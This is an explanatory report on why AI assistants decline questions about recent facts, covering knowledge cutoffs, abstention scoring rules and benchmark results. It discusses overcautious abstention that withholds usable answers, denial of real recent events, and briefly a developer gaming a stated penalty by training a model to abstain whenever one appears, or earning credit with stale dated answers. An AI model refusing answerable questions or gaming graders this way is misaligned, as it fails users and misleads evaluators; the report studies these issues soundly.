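# When AI assistants decline time-sensitive questions: causes, trade-offs and how to measure the cost

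## What it means for an assistant to decline a question about time

Many of the questions people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude concern things that change, like who holds an office, what a product costs or what happened this week. The language model inside an assistant gets most of its information from text that its developer collected months earlier, so its answer may be outdated or missing. Developers therefore train and instruct assistants to acknowledge the limits of their information. This protects users from invented answers, but it fails them when an assistant declines a question despite having a usable answer or being able to look one up.

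### Where a model's knowledge stops

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers build one. The developer first gathers and cleans a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes this text while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The model acquires most of what it can later state from memory in this stage. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, rewards the outputs that people prefer and penalises others. This turns a predictor of text into an assistant, and it also affects how readily the assistant says "I don't know". Developers can add recent facts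 afterwards, by further training or by connecting the model to a database, but they do not repeat pre-training for each day's news.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date, as stated by its developer, after which its training data contains little or nothing. Some developers publish a single date, such as 30 April 2026 for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic has published two. In a 2025 edition of its *Models overview*, the "training data cutoff" is the date the data ends, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were July 2025 and January 2025 respectively. A likely reason for such a gap is that people keep writing about an event for months or years, so the training data contains only early reports of the most recent events.

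The gap between a model's reliable cutoff and its training-data cutoff varies. The May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the two dates five months apart for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and as the same for Claude Opus 4.7. Both dates are June 2026 for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, which came out that September. A single date can also be ambiguous if the source doesn't specify which cutoff it means. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but that is the reliable cutoff for Sonnet and the training-data cutoff for Opus. The effective cutoff, after which a model's measured accuracy on dated facts falls, is often earlier than the stated date, as the research institute Ai2 reported in *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025).

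Two further components determine what an assistant can do about the age of its knowledge. One is the system prompt, a text that the developer places at the start of every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it supplies recent information and encourages certain behaviour. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *System Prompts* gave the current date as an example of such information, and the prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 had a line for the date near the top. Without today's date, a model cannot work out whether its knowledge is two weeks or two years old. Anthropic does not apply these prompts to its API, the interface through which other companies build products on Claude, so those companies have to supply the date themselves.

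The other component is a search tool. The model writes a query, software runs it on the web, and the model writes its reply from the results. In Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model decides whether to search. It should search for recent events, current prices and facts about people or organisations that might have changed, but not for established facts. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison of several subjects can take ten or more. Searches cost $10 per thousand. OpenAI also recommends web search to cover events after a model's cutoff. But companies that build on a model can leave search out.

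### Four kinds of time-sensitive question

A question is time-sensitive if its right answer depends on when somebody asks it or on when something happened. Researchers often use a narrower definition. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) counts a question only if it has a verifiable answer that can change over time. That includes the price of a share but excludes the winner of last month's election, which will never change but which a model with an older cutoff cannot have learned. The wider definition includes both, and it covers four kinds of question that lead to different kinds of error.

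The most common kind of time-sensitive question asks about a fact that may have changed. One example, the first of two used throughout this report, is "Who is the finance minister of country C?", asked eight months after the model's cutoff. This gap is ordinary, since anyone who asks GPT-6 Astra a question at the end of December 2026 is eight months past its cutoff. The model has learned a name that may no longer be right.

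Some facts are more likely to change than others. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is expected to change, from within an hour to never. The president of the United States changes every few years. For some questions, the rate of change also varies. The leader of the Olympic medal table changes by the hour during the Games, then stays the same until the next Games. These estimates are partly a matter of judgement. A language model assigned the classes, and its labels agreed with those of human annotators on 76 percent of a sample of 240 questions.

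The model has less information when a question is about an event after the cutoff. If the user asks who won an election held in month five, the training data may contain the candidates and some early polls, but no result. The model has no old answer to give, so any answer would be a forecast.

A window question asks what happened between two dates. The second recurring example is "Which companies released a new model in the last seven days?" To answer it, an assistant needs today's date, a list of releases with their dates, and some reason to think the list is complete. If the whole window falls after the assistant's training cutoff, its memory can supply little more than the names of companies to check. "None" would be a valid answer, but it is a strong claim, unlike "I don't know".

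Finally, many questions contain a word such as "latest" or "current". *Shared Doubt* (2026) includes the prime minister of Japan and the latest version of Android among its examples of time-sensitive questions. Both answers change over time, but only the Android question contains a word that makes this explicit. "Latest" means the newest item that exists, but from memory an assistant can give only the newest item in its training data. For products with regular releases, eight months is often enough for the two to differ. This kind of question overlaps with the others. For example, "the current finance minister" is the first example again, with the user's need for a present-day answer stated.

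### Six replies to one question

Suppose the cutoff was January 2026, when A was finance minister of country C, and the user asks in September 2026 who holds the post. A may still be in office, or B may have replaced A in May. The assistant cannot tell from memory which happened. It can reply in six ways.

| Reply | Example | What the user gets | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | "The finance minister is A." | A name, at once | If B took over, a wrong name with no sign of doubt |
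| Dated answer | "As of January 2026 it was A." | A name, and the age of the information | The user may overlook the date, or need today's minister |
| Hedged answer | "I believe it is A, but this may have changed." | A name and a warning | The warning does not tell the user how old the name is |
| Search | "It is B, who took office in May 2026", with a link | A current name and a source to check | Delay and cost; the page may be old, wrong or undated |
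| Abstention | "I can't confirm who the finance minister is." | No wrong name | The user leaves without A's name, which may be right |
| Denial | "It is A. There has been no change this year." | Nothing true, if B took over | The user may reject accurate news about B |

A dated answer is one that the assistant gives as of a named date. It is attractive in this example because it is true whether or not B took over, provided the model's information about January is correct, which it may not be. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with dated records of who held which post. Llama-2, an older model with a cutoff of September 2022 in their analysis, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was in office at the cutoff but had since left, so adding the cutoff date would have made the answer true.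 Asked who coached the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the same model named Thomas Tuchel. He had left well before the cutoff, so the answer would have been false even with the date added. Elbadry and colleagues put answers that match nobody in the record into a separate class, though they note that a gap in the record can produce the same result as an invented name.

A hedge is a statement of doubt attached to an answer that the assistant still gives. It can accompany a dated answer, and often should. A hedge such as "This may have changed" applies to nearly every office-holder, whereas a date lets the user combine the answer with what they already know, for instance that country C held an election in April.

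Denial means asserting that a real recent event did not happen. It is a wrong answer, and a bad one, because the assistant treats an event's absence from its training data as evidence that it did not happen. Denial can look like caution. If a user mentions that B has just taken office and the assistant replies that no such appointment exists, it is falsely correcting the user. Had it said "I have no information about that appointment", it would have been abstaining, and the statement would have been true.

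The window question leaves far fewer useful replies. Without search, the assistant could only guess at last week's releases, and a list of releases up to January 2026 would not answer the question. It should then abstain, and preferably suggest where to look. With search, it can find several releases, give a date for each and warn that the list may be incomplete. A bare "I can't confirm that" then becomes an unhelpful abstention, meaning one given when an available answer, with its uncertainty stated, would have served the user better. Whether an abstention is unhelpful therefore depends on what the model had in memory and which tools it could use, and cannot be judged from the wording alone.

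### What counts as abstention

Researchers draw the line between abstaining and answering in different places. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" but treats it as a spectrum. Full abstention is "I don't know" or some other refusal. Partial abstention mixes refusing and answering, as when a model says it cannot answer and then suggests a possible answer. Under this broad definition, expressing uncertainty is a form of abstention.

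For questions about time, it is more useful to define an abstention narrowly, as a reply that gives no answer to the question asked. A reply that names A with a warning is a hedged answer, which the user can act on or check. Counting both as abstentions would hide the difference that matters most to that user.

The survey also lists five kinds of wording that models use to abstain. A model may say that it cannot assist, reject the query, present several views without choosing one, add a cautious disclaimer because of some risk, or withhold a concrete answer because it lacks knowledge or certainty. Models usually use the last form for questions about recent facts. Rejecting the query is the right response if the question rests on a false premise, but it amounts to denying a real event if the question is about something that happened after the model's cutoff.

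Wen and colleagues express the decision whether to answer as a function of three scores between 0 and 1. For a question x and a possible response y, a(x) is how far anyone could answer the question, c(x, y) is the model's confidence in the response, and h is how well both fit human values such as safety and privacy. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. For scores in between, the designer chooses a rule that combines the three into a degree of partial abstention.

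In the finance minister example, the first and third scores are high because the question has an answer and giving it does no harm. The decision therefore depends on c, the model's confidence in a particular answer y. An answer that gives a date is a different y, with a different c. The model may be nearly certain that A was minister in January 2026 and much less certain that A is minister now. If a system scores only "A is the minister", c may fall below the threshold and the system may abstain, even though it could have said with high confidence that A was minister in January 2026.

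The data researchers use to test abstention has a similar problem. In the survey's standard setup, people label each question "should answer" or "should abstain", and over-abstention is the share of "should answer" questions on which the model abstained. Labels on time-sensitive questions go out of date. One dataset in the survey consists of questions about elections held in 2023, chosen because models at the time lacked the information. A model with a 2026 cutoff should answer most of them.

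### Two concerns that pull against each other

The argument for caution is that outdated answers are hard to recognize. Elbadry and colleagues observe that models produce them as fluently and confidently as correct ones. In their tests, existing methods for detecting uncertainty or error did little better than chance at identifying facts that had changed since the cutoff. Users have even less information to help them spot an outdated answer. If a journalist asks an assistant for the finance minister's name and prints A's four months after B took over, the assistant could have prevented the mistake by abstaining.

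Too much caution can withhold information that people need. If the same journalist is told only "I can't confirm that", they don't get A's name, the January date, or the hint that a quick look at the ministry's website would settle the matter. With enough repetition, the phrase also becomes uninformative, because the user hears it both when the model has no relevant information and when it has a good deal. Declining to answer also doesn't reduce the risk of error if the user then takes the name from a worse source.

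Developers acknowledge both concerns. Anthropic (2026) writes in its public summaries of model tests that an honest model should admit ignorance instead of guessing. It also lists dodging a question, or answering it too cautiously, among eight kinds of misleading behaviour, although that test covers sensitive political and social topics, not recent facts. Its test of factual knowledge, which covers 41 subjects and allows no web search, classes every reply as right, wrong or declined. On this test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong ones. Anthropic weighed the two against each other and rated the newer model higher, a judgement that depends on how heavily a wrong answer counts relative to a right one.

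## When declining is better than answering

Whether an assistant should answer depends on how likely it is to be right, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how much the user loses if it abstains. A simple rule combines these three factors and shows how the age of a fact affects the decision, and when a dated answer is better than either a plain answer or an abstention. The numbers in the finance minister example below are illustrative, not measurements of how often ministers change or how much users value an answer.

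### The basic rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and an abstention costs a points. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)c = p(1 + c) − c.

Abstaining earns −a. Answering is better when p(1 + c) − c is greater than −a, which rearranges to

p > (c − a)/(1 + c).

If abstaining does no harm, the assistant should answer only when its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), where c is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. This threshold is 50 percent when c is 1, 75 percent when c is 3 and 90 percent when c is 9. At c = 9, one wrong answer cancels out nine right ones. Abstaining often does some harm, since the user may lose time or turn to a worse source. This harm, a, is measured on the same scale as c and lowers the threshold. With c = 3 and a = 1, the threshold falls from 75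 to 50 percent. If abstaining is as bad as being wrong, the threshold is zero and the assistant should always answer.

The rule is much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow described the best rule for deciding when a pattern recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates the rule in its general form. A correct classification has a penalty of 0, an error has a penalty of 1, and a rejection has a penalty of d, which can differ from one input to the next. The system should reject an input if its best guess has a probability of 1 − d or less. In the scoring used above, a wrong answer loses 1 + c points compared with a right one, and an abstention loses 1 + a. Dividing both by 1 + c sets the error penalty to 1 and gives d = (1 + a)/(1 + c), so 1 − d is the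 threshold derived above.

### Risk and coverage

Chow's rule concerns one input at a time. To judge a system over many inputs, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, use coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk, its average loss on those inputs. If every error counts as 1, risk is the error rate on the answered inputs. Researchers who apply the idea to language models usually call it selective prediction. The model gives each answer a confidence score, and software withholds the answers that score below a threshold.

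Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines the risk-coverage curve, which plots risk as a function of coverage and shows the whole range of choices. A designer can set a maximum risk, say 2 percent, and look for the system with the highest coverage within that limit. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a common summary of the curve, the area under it. A smaller area is better because it means errors stay rare as the model answers more.

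Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It is 98 percent likely to be right on 40 of them, 80 percent likely on another 40, and 30 percent likely on the last 20, which are about events after its training cutoff. There is no penalty for abstaining.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Points if c = 0 | Points if c = 3 | Points if c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
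| The 40 surest | 40% | 2% | 39.2 | 36.8 | 32.0 |
| The 80 surest | 80% | 11% | 71.2 | 44.8 | −8.0 |
| All 100 | 100% | 23% | 77.2 | 8.8 | −128.0 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but the best policy depends on c. The model should answer every question if errors carry no penalty, 80 questions if c is 3, and 40 if c is 9.

A low error rate means little without the coverage, which is the share of inputs the system answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that a system can reach zero risk by rejecting every input. They also prove that this is sometimes the only way to guarantee zero risk, even if the system only has to separate two classes with a straight line. A developer who demanded that an assistant never state an outdated fact would face a similar problem, since almost any fact about the present could have changed since the training cutoff.

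### How a fact ages

For a fact that can change, p is the probability that the model's memory was right at the cutoff and that the fact has not changed since. If the fact changes at a constant rate of r times per year, the probability that it has not changed after t years is exp(−rt), which falls by the same fraction every month.

Suppose the model has a 98 percent chance of being right that A was finance minister of country C in January 2026, and that the post changes hands once every four years on average, so r is 0.25 per year. Eight months later, the probability that the post has not changed hands is exp(−0.25 × 8/12), or about 85 percent. The probability that A is minister now is therefore about 0.98 × 0.85, or 83 percent.

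If the penalty for a wrong answer (c) is 3 and the penalty for abstaining (a) is 0, the threshold is 75 percent and the assistant should name A. If c is 9, the threshold rises to 90 percent and the plain answer no longer meets it. By the same arithmetic, a plain answer remains acceptable for about 13 months after the cutoff when c is 3 and about four months when c is 9. Raising a to 1 lowers the threshold at c = 9 to 80 percent, which the plain answer meets.

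The result depends on the inputs. If the post changes hands every two years, the probability that A is still minister falls to 70 percent, which is too low even for c = 3. If it changes every eight years, the probability is just over 90 percent, which is enough for c = 9. The choice of cutoff also matters, since Anthropic's two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were six months apart. If the model's knowledge of ministers became unreliable six months before its data ended, the relevant gap is 14 months and the probability is 73 percent.

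Several systems already estimate how quickly facts go out of date. *HALO* (2025) works on temporal knowledge graphs, which are databases of dated facts. It uses the average time between past updates to estimate a fact's half-life, the time its validity takes to halve, and filters out facts whose validity drops too low. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running AI agents, applies a half-life to the confidence of each fact in an agent's memory, with a default of 30 days. In the minister example the half-life is about 2.8 years, but with the 30-day default, confidence in A would be below 1 percent after eight months. An assistant that relied on that default would decline nearly every question about who holds an office.

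*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) describes an older method that predicts how long a fact will stay true and lowers the model's confidence only after that time has passed, with no gradual decay before then. If a minister is expected to serve four years, the method would leave confidence unchanged at eight months, although some ministers leave early.

A constant rate is a crude assumption, because ministers tend to change after elections. Suppose country C was due to vote in April 2026, and about half of such elections bring in a new finance minister. The probability that A is still in office then falls below 50 percent, and a plain answer would fail even at c = 1. An assistant could make this adjustment from its training data, since election dates are often known years ahead.

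### What a date adds

The calculation so far compares only a plain answer with an abstention. The assistant can also say "As of January 2026 it was A", which is 98 percent likely to be true however many months have passed. The user may find this less useful than the current minister's name, so suppose it scores only part of a point when true and loses the full c when false.

| Reply | Probability of being true | Average points if c = 3 | Average points if c = 9 |
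|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 83% | 0.32 | −0.70 |
| Dated answer worth 0.7 | 98% | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Dated answer worth 0.3 | 98% | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Abstention | – | 0 | 0 |

If a dated answer is worth 0.7 of a full one, it is better than both the plain answer and abstention for any c between about 1 and 34, which includes both penalties, c = 3 and c = 9. If it is worth only 0.3, because the user needs to know who is minister today and cannot check, the plain answer is best at c = 3, but the dated answer is still best at c = 9. At c = 3, the two break even when the dated answer is worth about 0.39.

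These figures hold only if users notice the date. For a user who overlooks it, a dated answer is as risky as a plain one. At c = 9, a dated answer worth 0.7 is better than abstaining only if fewer than about 42 percent of users overlook the date. The assistant can reduce this risk by putting the date first and adding that someone else may now hold the post.

On the window question, an assistant without search could only guess, so abstaining scores better than guessing at almost any penalty for wrong answers. With search, the result depends on whether the list is scored as one answer or item by item. If an assistant finds ten releases and each is independently 95 percent likely to belong in the window, the whole list has only a 60 percent chance of containing no error. The list would fail a 75 percent confidence threshold, although each item would pass a 90 percent one. The assistant should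 still give the list and mark any item whose date it could not establish.

### Why tests reward guessing

Language models often guess when the rule favours abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to how developers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so *c* = *a* = 0 and the threshold is also 0. Any guess with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining, so a model that admits uncertainty will score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses whenever it is unsure.

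Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The researchers argue that the incentive to guess carries over into finished assistants because developers use such scores to choose training data and methods. Search does not remove this incentive, because when a search fails to produce a confident answer, guessing still scores better under this grading than admitting that nothing turned up.

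*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature* in 2026, shows how misleading accuracy can be by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better, but if a right answer earns one point and declining earns zero, GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.08 points.

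In the same experiment, when GPT-5-mini was instructed never to abstain, its share of right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by about 56. Declining was therefore the better policy for those questions unless wrong answers did almost no harm. But SimpleQA's questions are mostly about settled facts, so the result is only weak evidence of whether a model also abstains at the right times when facts may have changed.

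As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose giving the model a confidence target t with each test question. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Putting c = t/(1 − t) and a = 0 into the rule gives a threshold of exactly t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent (the 2025 paper prints 2, apparently by mistake) and 9 for 90 percent. Some exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties and announced them in advance.

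If a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, a model that declines often will score best under some penalties and a model that rarely declines will score best under others. A single model can do best under all of them if the test states a confidence target and the model adjusts how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, which means giving the most useful response in which the model's confidence meets the target. Their definition allows less specific answers. With a target of 90 percent, the best reply about the minister would be the one qualified with a date, since the answer without a date is only 83 percent likely to be right.

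The *Nature* version also tests whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. Each of four models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered every question twice, then abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61, even though it reduced errors. With a penalty of 1 for each error, it raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. When the question included the scoring rule, a version of the method helped all four models at every penalty, including zero. Developers who would reject the method when competing on accuracy would therefore adopt it if they competed under stated penalties.

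### Difficulties in practice

The right penalty for a wrong answer differs between users. If an assistant names the wrong minister, a quiz player may lose one point, while a journalist may have to publish a correction. The *Nature* version notes that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to set a penalty that reflects real harm, and settle for stated targets that may be somewhat arbitrary. But users rarely state a target when they ask a question.

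An assistant still acts on some threshold when nobody states one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39 percent. If that confidence were accurate, the threshold would suit a user who loses about 0.6 points for a wrong answer, but it would be much too low for the journalist. One solution is to make the decision outside the model. In one method from *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model outputs its confidence along with its answer, and a separate step withholds the answer if the confidence is below t. A news organisation and a quiz app could then use the same model with different thresholds. A dated answer avoids part of the problem because it can be the best reply for users with very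 different penalties.

A second difficulty is that models may misjudge how likely they are to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule with the same kind of threshold and notes that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model judges its chance of success accurately. The problem predates language models. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate.

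The rule does not need exact probabilities, though. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, a system only has to determine whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 80 percent, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88 or 96 percent. Errors matter most near the threshold, where the minister example falls at c = 3, and less for unchanging facts from long before the cutoff.

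Even a model with a good estimate may not apply the stated threshold to it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty in the prompt from 0.1 to 100, which should move the threshold from 9 to 99 percent, and found that models' decisions to answer or abstain hardly changed. The four models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the target rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so declining every question would have scored higher.

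That result suggests that a developer could game a published penalty by training a model to abstain whenever a prompt mentions one. Such a model would outscore all four of those models at the higher penalties without knowing anything. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) showed that a prompt's wording can sharply raise abstention even when the target stays the same, though it did not look for deliberate gaming. In its main tests, on 12 versions of small open models, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent at a target of 75 percent. With that line in place, raising the target from 50 to 90 percent should have increased abstention but instead lowered it by less than one point.

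Moon also trained one of these models to follow stated targets. After training on two targets, it answered 31 percent of questions at a target of 50 percent but only 17 percent at the easier target of 30 percent. At a target of 75 percent, it answered 1 percent of questions, but more than 93 percent when Moon added a request to keep the reply short. A version trained on four targets answered fewer questions as the target rose, but the same request made it answer almost all of them. The *Nature* results suggest that larger models may do better.

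Testing the same questions at several targets makes the test harder to game, because a model that always abstains will score zero even when errors carry no penalty. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions follow the target and which questions it answers. Dated answers would need a further safeguard, because a model asked who holds a post could earn easy points by naming whoever held it ten years ago and giving the correct date. A grader should therefore give less credit when the model could have given more recent information.

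## How well models know where their own knowledge ends

The rule in the previous section requires an estimate of how likely the model's information is to still be true. For the finance minister of country C, making that estimate requires today's date, the model's knowledge cutoff, and some sense of which facts near the cutoff the model learned. Researchers have tested these separately, and models can get any of them wrong.

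### Today's date

A model has no clock, so it takes the date from its prompt or, if the prompt gives none, uses a default year learned in training. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) measured that default in two ways in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* The first task gives the model the words "In [year] there" and compares the probabilities of possible next verbs. After "In 1960 there", for example, a past form such as "was" should be most likely. The researchers take the model's current year to be the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" together become more likely than "was" and "were". The second task asks the model for the year directly, in ten different wordings.

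When the prompt gave no date, the year an assistant treated as current in both tasks was within about a year of the end of its training data. In 13 base models, which have had no post-training, the tense-based year was off by 0.85 years on average. The stated year becomes consistent later in training. The base version of OLMo2-1B, a small open model from Ai2, gave widely different years depending on how the question was worded, but after fine-tuning on example conversations it consistently gave 2023. When the researchers moved the years in those examples forward by 200, the stated year also moved forward by 200.

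An assistant that isn't told the date therefore tends to answer as if its training data had only just ended. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that Google's Gemini 3, with its search tool switched off, kept denying that the year was 2025. Some assistants made the same error in January 2026, when they denied that Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, had been captured. A wrong default year can also cause abstention, because a model that takes the year to be 2024 will treat a question about 2025 as one about the future.

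A date in the system prompt corrects the year a model states more than the year implied by its verb tenses. The Stanford researchers tested OLMo2-1B with all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version fine-tuned with a dated system prompt stated the right year 94.6 percent of the time, but the year implied by its tenses matched the prompt only 1.7 percent of the time. Without that fine-tuning, the model stated the right year in about half of the cases. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the right year, and its tenses matched the prompt in 53 percent of cases, the best result of any model. Gemma3-27B stated the right year in 30 percent of cases, and its tenses matched in 26 percent.

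The year a model states and the year implied by its verb tenses seem to depend on different parts of the model. Models learn the link between years and tenses during pre-training, from a vast amount of ordinary text. In the larger OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues traced this link to a small component of the model's internal activity at the point where the year appears, and they could change the predicted verb by swapping in the activity from another year. They found no consistent pathway behind the stated year. In the smaller model, direct edits to the weights could shift either year while leaving the other almost unchanged.

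The 1.7 percent figure probably exaggerates the difficulty for assistants in everyday use, because most of the 351 years are decades away from the training data, while an assistant usually has to move its default by a year or two. OLMo2-1B's tense-based year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt, but a prompt that named 2029 moved it to 2029. The researchers did not test whether a model with two conflicting years declines more questions. They did show that a model can state today's date correctly without having adjusted everything else that depends on it.

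Users add to the problem when they leave out the year. In an informal test, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked about Alabama "in June" and assumed the question was about a month after its cutoff. Anthropic gives that model's cutoff as January 2025, so its knowledge covers June 2024 but not June 2025. A model can tell which June the user means only from today's date and the wording of the question. If it picks the later one, it has a reason to abstain, even if it could have answered the same question with "2024" added. The test used a single question, so it doesn't show how often this misreading happens.

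### Where a model's knowledge ends

Knowing today's date is of little use to a model that misjudges its own cutoff. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues estimated models' effective cutoffs using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. They gave models versions of the same documents from different dates and looked for the date whose versions the models predicted best. That date was often earlier than the stated cutoff because web crawls contain a lot of old material and developers' attempts to remove duplicates miss many near-identical copies. Older versions of a page can therefore outnumber the latest one.

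The method requires the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which developers of closed models seldom release. It can also give very early dates. For OLMo2-7B, whose training data ends in December 2023, van Adrichem and colleagues got an estimate of September 2018. That estimate is not necessarily wrong, since a model may assign the highest probability to the 2018 version of an encyclopedia article and still contain information about events in 2023.

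*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates where a model's knowledge ends from its answers alone. The researchers drew 1,713 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, about seven for each week, and kept those that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. One asks who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The prompt tells the model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it does not know. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and an algorithm searches for dates at which the average score shifts abruptly. The table compares these dates with the developers' stated cutoffs and with the cutoffs the models gave when asked.

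| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

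The cutoff dates that models report can be far too early. If GPT-OSS-120B declined everything after its reported cutoff, it would decline questions about two years of events that it partly knows. Grok-4 would do the same for about one year. A single date can also mislead when a model has two drops in the table. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such a model may have gone through one large round of training and then a more selective update.

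A drop in the score does not always mean the model knows less, because post-training can teach it to decline questions about events it learned about. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, while the share of questions it declined rose from 29 to 47 percent. If a declined question scores zero, the answers it did give averaged about 1.75 both before and after the drop, so the whole fall came from abstention. The model may have known less about 2023 and 2024 and correctly recognized this, or it may have become more cautious about things it knew. Telling which happened requires getting the model to answer the questions it declined.

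Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty in *FinCutBench* by making models choose an answer. Their test has 200 multiple-choice questions on financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fit a curve to accuracy that stays high, declines and then stays low, and they place the knowledge boundary at the month when accuracy reaches the low level. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, this month matches the developer's stated cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, it is June 2026, two months after the stated cutoff.

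A model's accuracy can fall gradually over several months around its stated cutoff. OpenAI gives 16 February 2026 as the cutoff of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's accuracy began to fall after November 2025 and reached its low level in June 2026. The June date is uncertain, because repeated sampling of the questions gave dates from March to June. The cutoff also varies by subject. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it is March 2026 for market movements and August 2026 for macroeconomics and policy. A model that answered everything before its stated cutoff and nothing after it would therefore get some questions wrong and decline others it could have answered correctly.

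*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) provides evidence from forecasting that harder questions do not fully explain why models do worse after their cutoffs. It uses the Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast. The models averaged 0.11 on questions from before their cutoffs, even though they had to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and 0.24 on later ones. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the same two groups. GPT-5.1's error jumped at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's jumped at its cutoff in January 2025.

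### What models know and what they claim to know

Even a model that has its cutoff right must still judge whether it knows a particular fact. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared what models know with what they claim to know, one fact at a time. Its test, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated facts about the US economy between 1999 and 2026: 1,353 monthly figures such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 month-end share prices and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The right answer is always the value published at the time, regardless of later revisions.

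Each fact appears in four separate multiple-choice prompts:

- **Value.** The model picks the right value. For US inflation in June 2023, the choices are 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 percent.
- **Recall.** The model sees every value twice, once with the claim "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess. Its choice gives both a value and a claim.
- **Predict.** The choices are paired in the same way, but the prompt asks for a prediction and the claim is about already knowing the outcome.
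- **Dated prediction.** The prompt adds an instruction to answer as if it were the last day of the previous month, here 31 May 2023.

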